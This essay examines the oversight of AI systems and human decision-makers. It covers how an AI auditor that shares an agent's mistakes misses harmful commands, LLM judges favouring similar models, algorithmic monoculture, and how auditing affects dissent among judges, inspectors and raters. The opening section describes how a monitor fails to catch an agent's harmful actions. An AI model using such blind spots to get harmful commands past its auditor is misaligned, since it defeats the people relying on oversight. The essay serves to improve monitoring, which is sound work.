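Shared mistakes are most dangerous when the AI auditor resembles the AI system that people are supervising. Suppose there are 100 harmful commands that an agent might consider. It recognises 90 of them as harmful and proposes only the other ten. An auditor that also recognises 90% of harmful commands will catch nine of those ten if its mistakes are independent of the agent's, but only two if it misses eight of the commands the agent missed. Both auditors would score 90% in a test on all 100 commands.

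The human overseer may be worse off with the auditor than without it. If she rejects one of the eight commands that the auditor rates as safe, her decision looks unusual, and an auditor meant to reduce inconsistency might then advise her to approve it.

There is evidence of such favouritism when language models mark other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, 39 other models' answers to difficult questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as right when another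 model gives it. The judges therefore exaggerated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Both studies rely on questions with fixed answers, and checking a command may be easier for an auditor than choosing it was for the agent, so a developer shouldn't assume that an auditor misses four fifths of an agent's harmful actions just because the same company made both. But the developer still needs to test the auditor on actions this agent proposed, since a general test can't show how much their errors overlap.

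### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. A common fear is that they will all fail together in unusual conditions, like fields planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can also do harm in ordinary conditions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker alone.

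In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. Under two fairly mild conditions, for any level of accuracy the firms have, there is a more accurate algorithm that both would choose to use even though together they would hire better people without it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is any good. Each firm's own ranking puts her first two thirds of the time, and otherwise second or third with equal chances. An algorithm puts her first 76% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices and miss her only when it ranks her last, so one of them gets her 88% of the time. If they rank separately, the second firm to choose often hires her when the first has missed her, and one of them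 gets her 92% of the time. Yet neither firm has reason to give up the algorithm while its rival uses it, because a firm then has a 44% chance of hiring her with the algorithm and a 42% chance with its own ranking.

The same figures would apply to two reviewers who can each investigate one of three suspicious actions by an AI agent. A manager who tested the reviewers one at a time would conclude that both should use the algorithm, but together they would then miss more harmful actions.

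However, the harm occurs only within a limited range. In the invented case, the firms do better overall by sharing the algorithm once it ranks the good candidate first more than 83% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much a related hiring market could lose and concludes that the danger to overall welfare doesn't seem grave. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) is less reassuring. It shows that a market with many firms can choose almost as if it had perfect information, even when each firm judges poorly, but only if the firms judge in their own ways. Even firms that use different language models may not do so.

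Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision isn't usually a moral problem by itself. If one employer's software rejects someone for no good reason, she can apply elsewhere. The problem arises when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, because the same arbitrary judgment can then exclude her from a broad range of opportunities.

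Raghavan, who co-wrote the original theorem, later answered this objection with the philosopher Brian Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They point out that the number of jobs stays the same whatever software employers use, so the same number of people end up without one. With a shared algorithm, the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the second. This changes who misses out, but it isn't clear that the result is less fair.

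This reply is persuasive for jobs, but it doesn't carry over well to oversight, because raters can call any number of chatbot answers harmful. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if every firm hired anyone whose score passed a fixed threshold, a candidate would have a better chance with many algorithms than with one. Harm ratings usually work this way. If an adviser mistakes a dialect for abuse, every rater who follows it may reject answers in that dialect, and no quota requires anyone to accept them.

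Switching to several models might help less than the rejected applicant in Creel and Hellman's example would hope. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same kind of job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the difference isn't all error, but it suggests that a second model often rejects the same applicants as the first. In some cases, a second decision-maker isn't possible. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) gives the example of a country's immigration decisions.

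Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of independent information a more serious concern than the exclusion of individuals. They propose combining the algorithms into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores. The ensemble can perform at least as well as the separate algorithms, though they doubt that building one is always practical. It works because each algorithm produces its own output before the outputs are combined.

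### Safeguards for independent judgment

A developer can apply the same principle to people by recording each rater's judgment before showing her the model's. The example of five raters at the beginning of this section shows how much this could help. Their figures would arise if the adviser's error were 11.5 points, independent of theirs, and every rater moved 78% of the way from her own score to the adviser's. Moving that far is close to the best use of the advice for a rater working alone. But if the developer recorded the five unaided scores, averaged them and took the midpoint between that average and the adviser's score, the error would be 7.3 points instead of 9.2.

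*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo to label what short sentences in eleven languages reveal about the speaker, such as whether he or she is a parent or a vegetarian. Annotators decided before anyone considered the model's output, and the paper cites the finding by Schroeder and colleagues as a reason for this. The researchers used disagreements between a model and older labels to choose which sentences people would relabel. A senior expert then checked some of the new labels that differed from a model's and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

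Gao and colleagues didn't test whether this kept the annotators independent. A model may have influenced them before they read any sentences, because GPT-4o helped to draft the guidelines by summarising patterns in earlier labels. Language experts revised the guidelines, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Searching for disagreements between the person and the model will rarely turn up a sentence that both got wrong. A random audit, which the project also included, is more likely to find one.

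Giving raters different advisers is a second safeguard, and it can help despite the evidence that models share mistakes. If each of the five raters had her own adviser, all equally accurate, and the advisers' errors correlated at 0.39 like those of Kohli's nine models, the error of the raters' average would fall from 9.2 to 6.7. At a correlation of 0.77, it would still fall to 8.3. This benefit depends on the advisers being equally accurate. Gorbett and colleagues warn that a more unusual model may make more mistakes, which can outweigh the benefit of its independence. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore compare models on both accuracy and error correlation.

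People may be the most useful second opinion, because their mistakes differ more from a model's. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model and three people rate recorded conversations with a voice agent, some deliberately damaged. When the researchers distorted eight recordings by cutting off the loudest parts of the sound, the people lowered their clarity scores on all eight and the model on none. The model lowered its scores for natural speech on four, where the people noticed no loss of naturalness. With so few recordings, only the largest differences are reliable. The researchers recommend keeping human checks for defects the model misses, and they describe the model's consistency as stability, not accuracy.

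A third safeguard is to have people decide a random share of items without the AI's advice. A court could do this to keep some sentences independent of a prediction system. This doesn't improve the advised decisions, but it preserves a record of what people think without help. Comparison with Schroeder's unaided group showed that the suggestions had made one reason for vaccination look nearly five times as common. A developer should also use only unaided labels to evaluate the model that gives the advice.

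### How to tell whether the safeguards work

To test these safeguards, a developer could randomly assign raters to work without advice, see the advice immediately, or see it only after recording a score. All three groups would judge the same items, for which experts had already established the correct answers. For each group, the developer could then calculate the raters' individual error, the correlation between their errors, and the error of their combined judgment. The correlation in the unaided group shows how much raters err together because some items are hard. If delaying the advice works, the errors in that group's first scores should be about as correlated as the unaided group's, and the scores should be no less accurate. Otherwise, raters may be guessing what the adviser will suggest or putting in less effort because they expect help.

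The items must include some that the adviser gets wrong. The following invented results come from 200 answers, 20 of which the adviser misjudges.

| | Unaided majority correct | Advised majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right (180 answers) | 150 | 178 |
| Adviser wrong (20 answers) | 14 | 5 |
| All 200 answers | 164 | 183 |

The advice raises the panel's accuracy from 82% to 91.5%, so most developers would keep it. But the panel now catches only five of the adviser's 20 mistakes, down from 14. This hardly matters if the mistakes involve trivia, but if they involve drug doses, the developer should withhold the advice on that subject. The missed mistakes also matter if the developer trains another model on the verdicts, because that model could learn to produce the kind of answer that the adviser wrongly approves.

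When nobody knows the correct answers, contradictions can reveal some of the errors that two AI auditors share. Gorbett and colleagues present each model separately with a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share at least one error. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of false agreement. A developer could do the same with paired claims about whether a command deletes a user's files.

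The minimum can be far too low. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, but in four of those they also reject the true one. Their answers in those four pairs are consistent but wrong, so the test finds only six of the ten shared errors. Two auditors that never contradicted themselves would pass the test even if they were wrong about the same commands every time.

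## Whether being audited discourages dissent

An auditor can change decisions even if it gives no advice, because people who know it records how often they differ from colleagues may try to differ less. Some will take more care, while others will give the usual answer despite believing it is wrong. Which response is more common probably depends on who sees the record and what they can do with it. Courts and government agencies have made very different choices about both.

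### Deviation warnings in Chinese courts

China's courts keep judgments nationwide in a single database. The Diplomat (2019) reported that many local courts were developing software that uses this database to show judges the decisions in similar cases. Some had also tried to build an "abnormal judgment warning" for judgments that differ significantly from those decisions. For example, if similar thefts had brought sentences of 6 to 10 months, a two-year sentence might trigger a warning.

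The comparison is much like the one in proposals to flag unusual American decisions for review, but in China it partly replaces an older form of control. China Justice Observer, a website about Chinese law, explains that court leaders used to review judgments while judges were still making them. Reforms that began in 2014 restricted this, which raised worries that judges would have no supervision. The Supreme People's Court then required judges to refer to similar cases.

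Alerts about a judge's cases can go to higher courts. The Jamestown Foundation describes a digital platform at a court in Yibin, where senior officials had worried that people would mistake their supervision for improper interference. Each court decides in advance which kinds of case the platform should flag, and the platform then warns higher-ranked courts. Judges also have their careers to consider, because Chinese courts appraise them on figures such as how often parties appeal. China Justice Observer reports that many judges consider this unfair, since an unhappy party doesn't prove that a judgment was wrong. A judge who is supervised and appraised in these ways has good reason to avoid a warning, even if no rule obliges her to change the sentence.

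There is little evidence of how often judges change a decision after software alerts them that it deviates from similar cases. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) argues that these alerts discourage nuanced reasoning, and that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it. This is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing judgments made with and without the alerts. *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?* (2024) analysed 523 judicial documents and found that more similar cases did not receive more similar sentences. This is hard to reconcile with strong conformity, although the study measured similarity from the wording of the documents and didn't test the software. *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* (Xu, 2025), which analysed more than 10,000 judgments, highlights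 another practice in Chinese courts, mandatory searches for similar cases. Researchers would have to separate the effect of these searches from that of the alerts.

In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues also caution that enthusiasm for governing by algorithm and attacks on the authority of judges, both of which are spreading worldwide, could be connected. China's top judge, Zhang Jun, warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms puts judicial fairness at risk, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

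### The French ban on analysing judges

A French law of March 2019 forbids reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. Researchers may still study how French courts treat a kind of case, as long as they don't use the identities of judges or clerks in this way.

The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, explaining that parliament wanted to prevent the profiling of judges, which could lead to pressure on them or help litigants pick a favourable court. Both reasons concern what outsiders might do with the record, so they are much weaker objections to a private report showing a judge how her decisions compare with her colleagues'.

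The ban protects judges from pressure to conform, but it also shields any prejudices they have from scrutiny, because it rules out the kind of study that exposed the gaps between American asylum judges. If two French judges treated the same kind of applicant very differently, the applicants' lawyers could not lawfully compile the figures to show it.

### Feedback for disability judges

The US Social Security Administration employs about 1,500 judges to hear appeals from people it has refused disability benefits. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how its appeals office began to use data on the judges' decisions. Staff recorded why higher bodies had sent cases back, then made colour-coded tables of how often each kind of error occurred in each place. The office could respond to a widespread error by rewriting an unclear policy or offering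 training, and it could tell individual judges about errors they kept making.

The office found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Judges and their staff had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to an acceptable decision. These shortcuts are not dissent that needs protecting, so feedback about them threatens independence less than a warning about an unusual outcome.

The agency's software, Insight, also mainly looks for errors. It checks a draft decision for about 30 possible problems, such as citing an age rule that doesn't apply to someone with the claimant's date of birth. Staff see the alerts before the agency issues the decision, and Insight doesn't recommend a remedy. The agency separately built a model to predict which claimants would probably win, and moved their cases up the queue. It didn't show the predictions to the people deciding the cases, to avoid prejudicing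 them.

Internal studies linked Insight to better drafts and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues say that formal evaluations have been limited. Their account is partly an insider's, because one of them, Gerald Ray, led the work on heat maps. The studies they describe cover quality and speed, and don't show whether judges became less willing to reach unusual conclusions.

Judges can also compare themselves with others. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes "How MI Doing?", a tool the judges' agency introduced in 2011. It shows each judge how their speed, output and rate of agreement with reviewers compare with local and national figures. It also lists the reasons higher bodies have returned the judge's decisions, with training on each. The tool didn't make judges uniform at once, since in 2013 a federal body reported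 that their rates of granting benefits ranged from 4% to 98%.

### Food inspectors and veterans' judges

Two audits without AI had very different results. *Does peer review work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial with food safety inspectors in King County, Washington. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compares reviewed and unreviewed draft decisions at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. The Board's audit wasn't designed as an experiment, but reviewers picked drafts at random, which made the comparison possible.

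| | Food inspectors | Veterans' judges |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the work | A randomly chosen colleague | Full-time staff attorneys |
| How much they reviewed | One day's inspections a week for 16 weeks | 5–10% of drafts for nearly 15 years |
| What followed a difference | The pair compared scores, and weekly meetings discussed unclear rules | The attorney sent the judge a memo about any legal error |
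| Result | 17–19% more violations found, and smaller differences between inspectors | No appreciable effect on appeals or reversals |

The paired inspectors scored the same kitchen independently and disagreed about violations in 60% of inspections. They often agreed about the danger but differed over whether to cite it. The gains appeared when inspectors later worked alone. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, write that the differences narrowed because the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations.

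Inspectors said they had learned from one another through peer review, although managers had feared it would cause quarrels and one inspector described an earlier attempt at standardisation as "torture". One veteran's habit of asking delis to take their meat slicers apart impressed three colleagues, because a slicer that looked clean had caused a salmonella outbreak the year before. His unusual practice spread because of the audit, whereas a system that compared inspectors only by their scores might have marked him as an outlier.

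The trial doesn't prove that peer review protects dissent. Nobody had a list of the violations present at each visit, so some of the extra citations may have been excessive. Some lenient inspectors may therefore have deferred to stricter colleagues against their better judgment. The programme also combined paired visits, meetings and new guidance, and the trial can't show which of these mattered.

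At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, reviewers have little power to discourage dissent. According to Curda, they look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable", most of the team must agree that an error exists, and the judge can ignore the memo reporting it. The Board doesn't check whether judges correct the errors, but it publishes the share of reviewed drafts without errors as its accuracy rate. Ho and colleagues conclude that this measure worked against correcting errors, because every recorded error made the Board look worse.

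SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* reports that the Board put its accuracy at 91–95%, but that when veterans appealed decisions the reviewers had passed, the court returned nearly three quarters of those decisions. David Ames, who used to run the review programme, says with Handan-Nader and colleagues in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that it served to reassure Congress. The Board replies that most returns result from agreements between the parties rather than a judge's ruling, and that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. These are fair points about the error rate, but they don't explain why reviewed drafts fared no better than others.

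The comparison suggests that people learn more from discussing a difference than from receiving a memo about it, and that an organisation shouldn't use the same figure to find errors and to impress its funders. It doesn't show that audits work when done by colleagues but not by managers, because inspecting a kitchen is very different from writing a legal decision, and the Board's audit was weak by design. Ho contributed to most of this research, so confirmation from other researchers would be valuable.

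Consequences can affect what people record. After King County later began posting inspection-based ratings at restaurants, inspectors cited fewer critical violations. In *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, Ho and Elias (2019) compared these citations with observations by independent inspectors whose reports never reached the restaurants. They attribute the drop to the ratings, which seem to have made inspectors less strict.

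### Raters whose pay depends on agreement

Companies that hire people to rate AI answers may use agreement with other raters to decide who gets a bonus or more work. The incentive this gives raters to agree is easy to calculate, but there appears to be no published trial that varies the rule for these raters and measures whether they give up considered minority views.

Suppose a company pays a rater a bonus of 5 cents whenever her label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. She thinks a joke about disability is harmful and expects 10% of her colleagues to agree. On average, she would earn half a cent for labeling it harmful and 4.5 cents for labeling it safe. Labeling honestly therefore costs her 4 cents per joke, or $8 over 200 such jokes.

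A minimum score for access to work can put more pressure on her. Suppose she must match her colleagues on 80% of items, and she usually matches them on 90% of ordinary items but only 10% of these jokes. If 10 of her 100 items are such jokes, she scores about 82% and keeps her job. If 20 are, she scores about 74% and loses it, although her standards haven't changed. To reach 80%, she would have to label about eight of the 20 jokes against her own judgment. Many algorithms that score raters when the right answer is unknown would then rate her as more reliable.

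Research on other workers suggests that auditing would discourage some people from dissenting. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) reviews experiments and other studies of how organisations manage frontline staff. When job-training centres had to meet targets for how many trainees found work, staff improved their figures by changing the services they provided and trainees' graduation dates. Other studies found similar behaviour among teachers, Navy recruiters and health workers. Paying for results worked best when the measure was close to the real goal, as with immunisation rates. Agreement is close to the real goal for questions with obvious answers, but far from it for questions such as whether a joke is offensive.

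Pressure can also come from sources other than pay. When supervisors at one private company watched their workers, the workers followed the official procedure more closely, and the company learned less about the better methods the workers had developed themselves. The review also cites an observation that American immigration judges can most easily keep their decisions from being reviewed by granting the applicant some form of relief. People under audit may therefore choose whichever decision attracts less attention, even if it isn't the majority's.

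Comparing people with their colleagues can improve their work. In *Assessing The Effectiveness Of Peer Comparisons* (2020), quality scores rose by 3.1 percentage points more for patients whose doctors saw how they compared with their peers than for patients whose doctors saw only their own results. But Ho and Sherman describe the evidence on rankings as mixed. In one trial, telling trainee health workers their rank lowered their exam scores, and in another, salespeople sold more after their employer stopped telling them their rank. The doctors' scores also measured the quality of care, whereas a rater's agreement score measures only how closely her ratings match those of other raters.

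### People harmed by unaudited decisions

Supporters of audits reply that unaudited discretion also harms people. In 2013, one disability judge in the San Francisco Bay Area granted 15% of claims and another more than 90%. In Illinois, case managers differed significantly in how often they took children from their parents, although cases were assigned almost at random. Ho also cites a study of 40 nuclear safety inspectors. Some detected more than 60% of violations while others detected fewer than 10%, which is a failure to detect violations rather than a form of dissent.

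Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer argue in *The New Due Process* (forthcoming 2027) that courts make so many errors that due process must cover how they manage their decisions, not only what litigants may do in a hearing. In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that federal agencies consider checking decisions for consistency as well as accuracy. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) adds that AI could let an agency evaluate every decision instead of a small sample. That would find more errors, but it would also mean that every decision is observed.

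The GAO asked the Board of Veterans' Appeals to study how consistent its judges were, and the Board refused. It said that judges must be free from pressure and that forcing them to be consistent would be inappropriate. The GAO replied that it wanted only a study, because a large gap between judges might mean that some had misunderstood the law. The GAO has the better argument. A judge can remain independent even if her employer knows how her decisions compare with those of other judges, and a study can withhold individual results from anyone who controls her career.

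A developer could divide the record of its raters' decisions in the same way. Raters would see their own unusual labels, while managers would see patterns across the group, such as a rule that people interpret in two ways. Pay and access to work would depend on evidence of carelessness, such as wrong answers to obvious questions, rather than on agreement. Glaze and colleagues similarly suggest that managers who collect data on staff could promise not to use it in performance evaluations. Raters who expect managers to break this promise will behave as if it didn't exist.

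### A test of who should see the record

A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to groups that differ in who sees the record. Nobody would see it in the first group, only the rater in the second, and both the rater and a supervisor in the third. A fourth group's pay could depend on it. All the groups would label answers whose correct labels experts had established, including some that most raters get wrong. These invented results show what to look for in the first three groups.

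| Who sees the record | Raters who dissent when the majority is right | Raters who dissent when the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 30% |
| The rater | 12% | 29% |
| The rater and a supervisor | 12% | 15% |

Both kinds of record reduce mistaken dissent equally, but letting a supervisor see the record also halves correct dissent. If the majority is right on 90% of answers, agreement with it rises by 7.3 percentage points when only the rater sees the record and by 8.7 when a supervisor also sees it. Accuracy rises by 7.1 points in the first case and 5.7 in the second. A developer who measured only agreement would therefore choose to show supervisors the record, even though this improves accuracy less.

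For questions without a correct answer, the developer could stop keeping the record after a few months and have the same raters judge some of the earlier items again. The developer would need to promise them, credibly, that nobody will link their answers to them. Raters whom the audit had persuaded would mostly keep their new answers. If many returned to their old ones, they had probably been hiding their views.
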